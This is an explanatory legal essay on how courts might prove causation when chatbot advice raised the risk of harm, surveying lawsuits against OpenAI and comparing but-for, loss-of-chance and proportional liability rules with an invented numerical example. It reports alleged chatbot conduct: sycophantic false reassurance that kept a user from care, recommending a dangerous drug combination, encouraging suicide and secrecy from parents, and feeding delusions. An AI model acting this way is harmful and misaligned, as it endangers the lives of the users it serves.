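# Proving causation when AI advice made a harm more likely: but-for, loss of chance and proportional liability

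## The problem: advice that raised a risk and a harm that might have happened anyway

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people claim damages from someone who wrongfully harmed them. The claimant has to prove that the wrong caused the harm, which is hard when the wrong was bad advice. Advice makes some decisions more likely, and decisions make some outcomes more likely, but people often ignore good advice or escape harm after receiving bad advice. Courts have long faced this problem in claims against doctors. It now arises with advisory systems, meaning AI systems that tell a person what to think or do and leave the decision to that person. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a symptom, and the answer raises the user's risk of a harm that then occurs, often nobody can prove that the harm would not have happened anyway.

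Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, brought a lawsuit of this sort against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 22 July 2026, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. ("Developer" here means the company that builds the model or the advisory product and can change how it behaves.) According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, Winters alleges that he spent months asking the chatbot about worsening symptoms, and that when he described tenderness in his groin, it answered that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous." On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Doctors found clots in both lungs. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

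Even if all of this is true, it is unclear what would have happened if ChatGPT had told Winters to see a doctor at once on the day he mentioned his groin. He might have gone, and the doctor might have found a clot and treated it in time. He might also have stayed at home, seen a doctor who missed the clot, or had the embolism despite treatment. Winters says in a statement published by his lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that he had had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. That helps his case, since six weeks is a long time in which to catch a clot, but it doesn't settle what he would have done in that time if ChatGPT had advised him differently. OpenAI's public reply concerns the same weakness in his case. The company said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and, as The Next Web reports, objected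 to treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions."

### Three kinds of bad advice

Winters mostly alleges reassurance that delays help. The user already has a dangerous condition that the developer did not cause, and the bad advice keeps the user away from people who could have treated it. This kind of advice raises the hardest questions of causation because some patients with the condition die even with prompt treatment.

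A harmful recommendation is different because it adds a new danger. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They allege that on the day he died the chatbot "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a prescription drug for anxiety, with kratom, a supplement sold as an energy booster, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The Xanax was supposed to relieve the nausea that kratom had given him, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. OpenAI responded that the exchanges took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the product is no substitute for medical care.

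In an October 2026 lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she tapered off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Her daily dose of lamotrigine went from 400 milligrams to zero, and she died. No court has tested the allegation that the taper contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

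A third kind of case involves encouragement of self-harm. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over conversations that they say convinced him life was only suffering. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) had made a similar claim. In a statement from Tech Justice Law (2026), the Habib family's lawyers stress that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These facts support the argument that his risk would have been close to zero without the chatbot.

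Real cases do not always fit one kind. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT told him to treat his dizziness with extreme rest in a recliner, and that one of his doctors blamed this immobility for the embolism, as Hansen reports in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*. The Next Web reports a weaker claim, that doctors said the immobility likely made the embolism worse. If the rest created the clot, sound advice might have prevented it, and Winters has a fairly strong case on causation. If the clot was already there, he has to show what earlier treatment would have done.

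These claims are all still allegations. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the group, known as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, had grown to 33 lawsuits, including the Habib case, and Judge Ethan Schulman had yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. While that question is open, a finding on causation is probably some way off.

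### What a claimant has to prove

Most of these lawsuits rest on negligence, strict product liability, or both. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law gives damages for that kind of harm. In strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the defendant was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so it is uncertain whether they will extend strict product liability to chatbots. OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News. If it wins that argument, it will avoid strict liability, but causation will still be an issue, because under either theory the claimant must prove that the breach or defect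 caused the harm.

"Breach" here means the fault on both routes, whether careless design, a defect or a missing warning. It is a separate question from causation, but evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Hansen reports that Winters's lawyers cite research in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, missed high-risk emergencies in over half of acute cases. That failure rate is evidence of breach, though only indirect evidence, because OpenAI released ChatGPT Health in January 2026, six months after the embolism. It doesn't show whether Winters would have gone to hospital if the answers had been better. Advice can also cause a death without anyone being at fault, as when a chatbot gives advice that any competent doctor would have given and a user dies from following it.

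The usual test for causation is the but-for test: the defendant's fault is a cause of the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The claimant has to meet this test on the civil standard of proof, which asks whether something is more likely than not. Lawyers also call this standard the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities, and usually read it as a probability above 50%. A claimant who gets over the line receives full damages, and one who falls just short receives nothing. (Courts also ask whether the harm falls within the scope of the defendant's responsibility, and there a developer can argue that the user's own free choice breaks the chain. That is a question about fairness and policy, and it comes up only after the factual one.)

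The but-for test removes the fault and leaves the rest of the world as it was. For Winters, the comparison is therefore with a ChatGPT that gave sound advice, and usually not with a world without ChatGPT. The background risk is the risk a person would have faced with sound advice.

Lawyers who deal with toxic chemicals distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. The same distinction works for advice. Few people would deny that false reassurance about a blood clot can kill someone, so the dispute in a case like Winters's is almost entirely about specific causation.

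### Two uncertain links

Bad advice caused a harm only if it changed the decision and that decision changed the outcome.

A court has to decide whether the claimant was someone who would skip or delay care because an AI said it was unnecessary. Hansen cites a survey by The Mesothelioma Center in which 52% of Americans said they had used AI to check their symptoms. One in three of those users said they would skip or delay care if the AI told them it was unnecessary. That is a large number of people, but they were predicting their own behaviour, and the other two thirds did not say they would do the same.

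Chat logs are of limited help in proving causation. Winters alleges that the chatbot praised him for staying at home and told him that what he had just done was "a form of worship." A jury could read this as proof that the conversations were keeping him in his recliner, or as a record of a man who had already made up his mind. The same ambiguity affects one of the main complaints about these systems, that they are sycophantic and tend to agree with whatever the user seems to want. Sycophancy is a good argument for breach, but it makes causation harder to prove, because a user who wanted to stay at home might well have done so without the chatbot's agreement. Winters's lawyers answer that months of agreement isolated him from family, friends and doctors who would have pushed back. That may be right, but the logs cannot show what would have happened without those conversations.

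In Nelson's case too, it is arguable whether the chatbot's advice changed his decision. On the evening of his death he asked it whether Xanax could relieve nausea from 15 grams of kratom, according to Deseret News, so he may have thought of taking Xanax before the chatbot suggested it. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had sometimes refused to answer his questions about drugs, and the newer model at times listed dangers along with its advice, as Engadget describes in *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Perhaps a flat refusal would have stopped him that evening. His mother says he truly thought he was finding out how to be safe, which supports this possibility, since someone with that aim might have heeded a clear warning.

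The outcome might also have been the same without the advice. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that Nelson died from a combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol. An expert would have to say whether the kratom and alcohol would have killed him without the Xanax. In the Wan case, the expert would have to estimate her risk on her usual dose, which was presumably much lower but not zero, since people who take their epilepsy medicine can still die of seizures. For a patient with a clot, the expert would have to estimate the chance that hospital treatment would have failed.

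The hardest causal link to prove differs among the three kinds of advice. With a harmful recommendation, proving that the user followed it will often establish most of the case, because a toxicologist or a neurologist can testify about whether following it caused the harm. With encouragement of self-harm, the decision and the outcome are so close together that causation depends almost entirely on whether the conversation changed the person's mind. With reassurance, it is hard to prove both that the advice changed the user's decision and that the decision caused the harm.

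The but-for test is about the final harm, so the claimant must show both that the advice changed the decision and that the decision changed the outcome. A claim can therefore fail even when each link is more likely than not. If there is a 70% chance that the advice changed the decision, and a 70% chance that the decision then changed the outcome, the chance that both happened is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is below the 50% that the claimant must exceed.

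### The blood-clot example

We can use an invented case to compare legal rules in monetary terms. All of its numbers are made up and are not based on any study of chatbots or embolisms.

A thousand users have a clot in the lung and describe their symptoms to an advisory system. If the system gives sound advice, 800 of them go to hospital and 200 wait. If it falsely reassures them, 400 go and 600 wait. Of the users who go to hospital, 5% die, compared with 25% of those who wait.

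| | Go to hospital | Deaths among them (5%) | Wait | Deaths among them (25%) | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 800 | 40 | 200 | 50 | 90 |
| Reassurance | 400 | 20 | 600 | 150 | 170 |

The background risk is 9% (90 deaths in 1,000), and the risk with reassurance is 17% (170 deaths in 1,000). The relative risk (the risk with the fault divided by the background risk) is 17/9, or about 1.9. Reassurance has led to 80 excess deaths, but nobody can say which 80. The 170 bereaved families all have much the same chat log, and 90 of them would have been bereaved anyway.

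What a court would like to know about any one of these deaths is the probability of causation: the probability that a harm which has occurred would not have occurred without the fault. On simple assumptions it is the added risk divided by the total risk:

probability of causation = (risk with the fault − background risk) ÷ risk with the fault

Here that is (17 − 9)/17, or 80/170, which is 47%. The formula can also be written as 1 − 1/(relative risk), so the probability passes 50% only when the fault has more than doubled the risk. In the example, the fault did not quite double it.

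Now suppose a claimant can prove from chat logs that a particular victim waited. Of the 170 deaths, 20 were among people who went to hospital despite the reassurance. The other 150, including all 80 excess deaths, were among people who waited. The probability of causation for this victim therefore rises to 80/150, or 53%, which is above the 50% threshold.

The 53% comes from multiplying the probabilities of the two links. Of the 600 people who waited after reassurance, 200 would have waited even on sound advice, and 400 waited because of the reassurance. At a death rate of 25%, those 400 account for 100 of the 150 deaths, so the chance that the advice changed a dead victim's decision is 67%. If the 400 had gone to hospital, 20 of them would still have died, so among the 100 deaths, the chance that the decision changed the outcome is 80%. Two thirds of 80% is 53%. If a family could prove that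 the victim would have gone to hospital on sound advice, perhaps because a relative was standing by with the car, the chance that the advice caused the death would rise to 80%.

These figures assume that the reassuring answer saved nobody, either by leading someone to go to hospital who would otherwise have waited, or by keeping someone at home who survived there but would have died in hospital. If it did save some people, it caused more than 80 deaths, because 80 is the number it caused minus the number it prevented. The formula also applies the average risk to every user, although individual users' risks differ.

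If we value each death at $1 million, the excess deaths amount to a loss of $80 million. There are four main rules for what one victim's family should receive.

Under the ordinary but-for test, the family receives nothing when the probability of causation is 47% and the full $1 million when the logs raise it to 53%.

Under the doctrine of loss of chance, a court awards part of the damages when the fault reduced the victim's chance of a better outcome. A family without such logs would receive $80,000, because reassurance cut the chance of survival by eight percentage points, from 91% to 83%.

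Under proportional liability, damages equal the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation, whether that probability is above or below 50%. The family therefore receives about $471,000, or about $533,000 with the logs.

Under the exceptional rule of material increase in risk, proof of a raised risk is enough for liability, so the family receives the full $1 million either way. A presumption of causation has the same result unless the developer can prove that the victim would have died anyway.

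## The case for keeping the ordinary test

Under the but-for test, a family in the blood-clot example gets nothing if it can prove only the reassurance and the death. The developer pays nobody, even though its fault caused 80 deaths. Defenders of the test can admit that this is uncomfortable, but their argument starts from the purpose of damages.

Damages go to a particular person, and the usual reason for making a particular defendant pay them, which philosophers of law call corrective justice, is that the defendant caused that person's loss and ought to make it good. If the defendant did not cause the loss, that reason does not apply, however careless the defendant was. A regulator can still fine a company for behaving dangerously when nobody was hurt, but a fine goes to the state. Of the 170 deaths in the example, the clot would have caused 90 anyway. If the developer pays $1 million for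 each death, $90 million goes to families whose loss it did not cause. Those families have suffered terribly, but so have the families of people who die after sound advice, and few people would say the developer should pay them.

If the developer wronged all 170 victims by exposing them to extra danger, it also wronged the 830 users who survived, because it exposed all 1,000 to the same danger. Survivors generally have no claim, though, because tort law doesn't usually count a danger that has passed as a harm. So unless the law compensates survivors too, the bereaved have to prove something more than risk. This is a strong argument against compensating risk as such, but a weaker one against a rule that uses the size of the risk only as evidence of who was probably harmed.

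Another reason to keep the but-for test is that the user makes the decision. A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong pills acts directly on a patient, while an advisory system gives the patient one more thing to weigh, alongside the cost of an ambulance, a spouse's opinion or a dislike of hospitals. In the example, 200 of the 600 people who waited after reassurance would have waited anyway. A rule without the but-for test would treat those 200 as if the chatbot had kept them at home.

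This argument has limited force because people consult advisory systems in order to be influenced by them. It does support asking whether the advice changed the decision, which courts already ask when a surgeon fails to warn of a risk. In those cases the patient also made the decision, and will naturally say in hindsight that a warning would have changed it. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court addressed this problem by asking what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if warned. A judge could ask the same question about someone who consulted a chatbot about chest pain.

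Defenders also want the same rule to apply to people and AI. Suppose a nurse on a telephone helpline and a chatbot give two callers the same false reassurance, and both callers die. It would be odd if one family had to prove causation and the other did not. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) makes the general point that English common law rules developed for good reasons, and that those reasons still hold for AI, sometimes with more force. Separate rules would also be awkward where people and AI systems work together. A hospital that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the tool, but it may be able to recover some of the damages from the developer. If a looser rule of causation applied only to AI, a patient might lose against the hospital and win against the developer over the same missed tumour.

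The weakness of this argument is that it counts only against a special rule for AI, not against changing the rule for nurses and chatbots together.

### But-for and "substantial factor"

Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, and they do not usually hear the words "but for". A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

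California's substantial factor test is usually no easier to satisfy than the but-for test, though it sounds easier. Under the jury instruction for ordinary cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the substantial factor test normally includes the but-for test. A family that can show only a 47% probability of but-for causation should therefore lose in California too.

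The but-for and substantial factor tests differ when each of several causes was enough by itself. In the textbook case, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither fire is a but-for cause, so under a strict but-for test neither fire-setter is liable. Under the substantial factor test both are liable, and judges leave out the further sentence for this reason. Something similar could happen with advice. Suppose a man with a clot asks two chatbots about his symptoms, both falsely reassure him, and either answer alone would have kept him at home. Each developer can truthfully argue that the man would have stayed at home without its product.

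People can easily overstate how often this matters, because a harm can have any number of but-for causes. If a warning from either chatbot alone would have sent the man to hospital, both answers are but-for causes of his staying at home, and the ordinary test establishes causation against both developers. For the same reason, a developer can't disprove causation just by showing that a doctor, a parent or the user also contributed.

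The highest court in Massachusetts relied on this point in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). Laura Doull had seen a nurse practitioner about shortness of breath, and the nurse practitioner did not diagnose the blood clots in her lungs. Doull later died of complications. A jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused the harm. Doull's family appealed, arguing that the judge should have instructed the jury on the substantial factor test instead of the but-for test. The court upheld the verdict and returned Massachusetts to the but-for test for most negligence cases, including those with several possible causes. It thought the word "substantial" confused jurors and could let them skip the question of whether the negligence had made any difference. It kept an exception for cases where each of several causes was enough to produce the harm on its own, and did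 not decide whether to change the rule for toxic exposures.

If the court was right about jurors, the wording could matter a good deal for families at 47%. Jurors in a real case won't see that number, and a juror who asks whether bad advice "contributed" to a death may well answer yes, but would hesitate if the question were whether the patient would have lived without it.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Statement

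The fullest official attempt to apply ordinary causation rules to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published in final form on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The Taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology. Its Statement does not bind judges but may well influence them. Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group consulted on the Statement, points out that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

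*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the Statement's message as being that the common law can adapt. On causation, the Statement distinguishes cases where evidence is missing because someone destroyed it or never collected it from cases where the evidence is complete but inconclusive because nobody can explain why an AI system behaved as it did.

For missing evidence, English judges already have a remedy. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed for hearing loss against an employer that had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach has made a fact hard to prove, the judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The Statement's drafters think this could apply when an application developer ought to have recorded certain inputs and did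 not, according to Mandagere. (Experts may also be able to fill some gaps by experimenting on the system.)

In the blood-clot example, reading the evidence benevolently could decide a case. Suppose the developer had a duty to keep chat logs but deleted them, so the family cannot show that the victim stayed at home. A judge who read the remaining evidence benevolently might accept that the victim did, which would raise the probability of causation from 47% to 53%. But this approach will not help much with the harder question of what the victim would have done after sound advice, because no record of that ever existed for the developer to keep.

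The final Statement also discusses "material contribution to damage", a principle that courts have mostly used for industrial disease and clinical negligence. It fills the gap left when several wrongdoers cause a harm together but none of them is a but-for cause, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain. They report the Statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. (The example needs one more assumption. If it took both discharges to cross the threshold, each plant would be an ordinary but-for cause. The special principle is needed only if either discharge was enough alone.)

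Mandagere limits this principle to cases with more than one wrongdoer, where the damage would not have occurred without their combined actions. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes wrongdoers who each contribute to a harm that "would have occurred in any event". The two descriptions agree if "in any event" means "even without any one of them". On that reading, the principle would help the man whom two chatbots reassured. It would not help most victims in the blood-clot example, because the other possible cause of death is the clot, not a second wrongdoer. Their families would need something like the exceptional rule that the House of Lords created for asbestos victims in *Fairchild* (2002).

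The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) objects to a passage in the draft suggesting that courts may well approach causation differently where evidence is difficult, but that whether they will do so for AI "remains to be seen". The association argues that this uncertainty makes any case very risky for the firm that takes it on, so injured people will struggle to find a lawyer. That is a fair practical complaint, but it is not quite an argument against the ordinary test, because a clear statement that the but-for test always applies would remove the uncertainty and leave many of the association's clients worse off.

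### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

The dispute over causation in *Raine v. OpenAI* is already fairly clear. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the *First Amended Complaint* of his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. They allege that it later encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them how he felt.

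OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company relies on his statements to the chatbot that for several years before using it he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The company also says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times.

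If the earlier risk factors had already put him in great danger, it is harder to show that he would have lived without the chatbot's alleged encouragement. But a defendant has to take victims as it finds them, so a vulnerability that made the advice more dangerous is no defence. Proof that the same death would probably have happened anyway would defeat the claim, but years of suicidal thoughts do not prove that, since most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide.

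The 100 referrals seem to be OpenAI's best evidence. They suggest that he repeatedly received sound advice and did not act on it, which is reason to doubt that better advice would have saved him. But if the fault was the encouragement, the information about methods and the advice to keep quiet, the right comparison is with a chatbot that made the same referrals and did none of those things. His failure to act on referrals mixed with encouragement is weak evidence of what he would have done with the referrals alone. The referrals may even help his parents prove breach, because they suggest that OpenAI's software was detecting the danger while the conversations continued.

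OpenAI's filing also blames Raine's failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Other people's failures do not defeat a but-for claim, and if the chatbot did persuade him to hide his feelings from his parents, their failure to respond was partly a result of the alleged fault.

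*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports the company's argument that Raine's misuse of the platform caused his actions. According to Gizmodo, he was not supposed to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, use it for self-harm or get round its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as 1001rss reports. California law at least partly favours Edelson. Misuse of a product is a complete defence there only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager ignoring the terms of service is easy to foresee. Lesser fault by the user reduces the damages but does not end the claim.

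English law similarly reduces damages for contributory negligence. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the Taskforce's final Statement treats contributory negligence as a question of fact that depends on the kind of user and how far they checked the AI's output. Mills & Reeve adds that courts are less likely to find non-commercial users negligent. So courts can already take account of the user's decision without treating it as the only cause.

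### When a later act breaks the chain

A claimant who passes the but-for test can still lose if a court decides that someone's free and deliberate act came between the fault and the harm and relieved the defendant of responsibility. American lawyers call this a superseding cause. The main exception is for acts of the kind that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a door unlocked cannot use the burglar's choice to enter as a defence.

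Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court allowed a claim where the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition in which the victim acted on an uncontrollable impulse, but not where the victim could have controlled the act. The House of Lords went further in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). It held the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner of sound mind because they had a duty to guard against it, though it halved the damages because he was partly responsible. An AI developer does not hold its users in custody, and whether it owes them a comparable duty is an open question. If it does, it can hardly argue that a suicide it should have guarded against relieves it of liability.

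The two lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg show how much it can matter whose death is at issue. In August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in their Connecticut home. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court. The administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, sued in federal court and expressly pleaded but-for causation, alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

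Adams's estate has to deal with a killing by a third person, but OpenAI cannot argue that Adams chose to trust a chatbot. Soelberg's estate does face that argument, and its evidence about his state of mind could help either side. The more deluded he was, the less free his final acts were, and the less likely they are to break the chain of causation. But if he was that deluded before he began to rely on ChatGPT, the but-for test becomes harder to meet. The estate therefore needs to prove that he was vulnerable enough for ChatGPT to draw him in, but would not have reached the same point without it. Its lawyers, Hagens Berman, say that his mental health began to decline in 2018 and that he had shown signs of suicidal behaviour. Their complaint also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", and OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote that phrase in its defence.

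On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. His reasoning suggests that one estate could win and the other lose, though he was ruling on which court should hear the case and decided nothing about causation.

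The mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is a harder case for claimants because a planned massacre is a highly deliberate human act. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow may also struggle to satisfy the but-for test if the gunman had already decided to kill and could have found the same help elsewhere.

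Even so, courts have sometimes held the source of a message liable for what a stranger did in response. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because the contest made reckless driving likely. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a young man to kill himself. The court sharply distinguished a recorded song from a station urging listeners on in real time. A chatbot that responds individually to what each user has just typed seems closer to the station, though less so if the user has hidden his purpose.

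The developer might also argue that its AI system broke the chain of causation by learning something nobody programmed. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers worried that this would leave victims with nobody to sue. According to Mandagere, the Statement compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose acts do not usually break the chain even when deliberate.

No court appears to have ruled on these causation arguments in a chatbot case in 2026. The best candidate for such a ruling was a Florida lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Most of its claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The California litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot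 harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

### Nothing at 47%, everything at 53%

The obvious objection to the ordinary test is that the award jumps when the probability of causation passes 50%. In the blood-clot example, a chat log showing that the victim was still typing from the sofa that night adds only six percentage points to that probability, but it raises the award from nothing to $1 million. Such a small increase seems a poor reason for that difference.

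Defenders of the ordinary test can answer that civil trials treat every disputed fact as all or nothing. When a driver is liable only if the light was red, a witness who raises the jury's estimate that it was red from 47% to 53% also raises the award from nothing to full damages. Few people think a driver should pay 47% of the damages when the light was probably green.

Defenders of the ordinary test can add that the log is more important than the difference of six percentage points suggests. The 47% is an average over the 150 victims who waited and the 20 who went to hospital despite the reassurance, and the reassurance cannot have caused the deaths of those 20. A court can tell from the log which group the victim belonged to.

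Better evidence also makes the test more accurate. The table below shows what happens if all 170 families sue and the court learns more and more about each victim.

| What the court knows about each victim | Families paid | Paid although the victim would have died anyway | Unpaid although the advice caused the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reassurance and the death | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Also whether the victim waited | 150 | 70 | 0 |
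| Also whether the victim would have gone to hospital on sound advice | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Wrong results fall from 80 to 70 to 20. An all-or-nothing rule gives both sides a strong reason to look for this evidence, because a single fact can decide the whole award.

The test does quite well even when the evidence is poor. The American evidence scholar David Kaye argued in 1982 that a 50% threshold minimizes the total amount of money wrongly paid or wrongly withheld. In the top row of the table, that total is $80 million under the but-for test. If the developer instead paid every family 47% of its loss, 80 families would each receive about $529,000 too little and 90 would each receive about $471,000 too much, for a total error of nearly $85 million. This result depends on counting every dollar of error equally. Someone who thinks one $1 million error is worse than ten $100,000 errors will prefer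 the proportional payment.

The defence is least convincing when the same fault reaches many people. Across unrelated traffic cases, a 50% threshold will sometimes favour claimants and sometimes defendants, so its errors may roughly cancel out over time. They need not cancel out in cases against an AI developer, because one model can give the same bad answer to every user with the same symptoms. If the evidence never gets past the top row of the table, the developer pays nothing for 80 deaths among every thousand users for as long as the fault persists. Defenders can reply that regulators should stop this, but that reply depends on regulators actually doing so.

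## The case for paying for the lost chance

Loss of chance comes from claims against doctors. Many patients with advanced cancer will probably die even with excellent care. Under the but-for test, a doctor who treats only such patients would hardly ever pay damages for a mistake, however bad, because each family would have to prove that a patient who was likely to die anyway would have lived with proper care. Under loss of chance, the doctor pays part of the damages.

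In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983), a health provider was slow to diagnose a man's lung cancer. An expert put his chance of surviving five years at 39% with a prompt diagnosis and 25% with the late one, so the delay raised his risk of death from 61% to 75%. He died. The probability that the delay caused his death was 14/75, or 19%, so his family had no case under the ordinary test. The Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, objecting that the ordinary test would give doctors a "blanket release from liability" for any patient whose chance of survival was below 50%.

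The leading case in Massachusetts looks more like the AI cases, because the patient heard for years that he had nothing serious. As Chief Justice Marshall recounts in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of heartburn to his new doctor in 1995. The doctor knew that Matsuyama had an unusually high risk of stomach cancer, but ordered no tests and recommended over-the-counter medicine. Scans revealed a tumour in May 1999, and Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. It valued the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125.

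The court upheld the award. Marshall reasoned that a chance of survival has value even when it is below 50%, and objected that the ordinary test makes a doctor pay full damages for the death after destroying a 51% chance but nothing after destroying a 49% chance.

### Which courts accept the doctrine

In *Probabilistic Tort Law*, Pressman (2026) cites a 2015 survey of the 50 American states by Lauren Guest and colleagues. They counted 24 states that had adopted some version of loss of chance, 17 that had rejected it, four that had put off the decision and five that had not considered it. Two of those five have since ruled, both in 2020. North Carolina's Supreme Court left the matter to the legislature, and Hawaii's said that its substantial factor test could serve the same purpose without a new doctrine. Maryland's highest court reaffirmed its rejection in 2022. Oregon's Supreme Court accepted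 the doctrine in 2017 for a patient who had survived a stroke with lasting injuries.

Neither California nor Florida is among the 24 states. A California appeal court rejected loss of chance in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), so the families in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* probably cannot rely on the doctrine unless the state's law changes.

Maryland's court objected in *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital* (1990) that a partial award is wrong in every case, because the negligence either killed the patient, and the family should receive everything, or did not, and the family should receive nothing. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, accepts that the ordinary test produces fewer errors. But when nobody can find out which patients the negligence killed, Simons thinks the number of errors matters less than whom they favour. Among patients who would probably have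 died anyway, every error under the ordinary test favours the negligent doctor.

English judges have refused to award damages for lost chances of health. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital missed the injury for five days. He was left with a permanent disability that he would have had a 75% chance of suffering even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him 25% of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award, reasoning that the outcome was already determined when he reached the hospital because, on the balance of probabilities, too few blood vessels had survived the fall for treatment to work.

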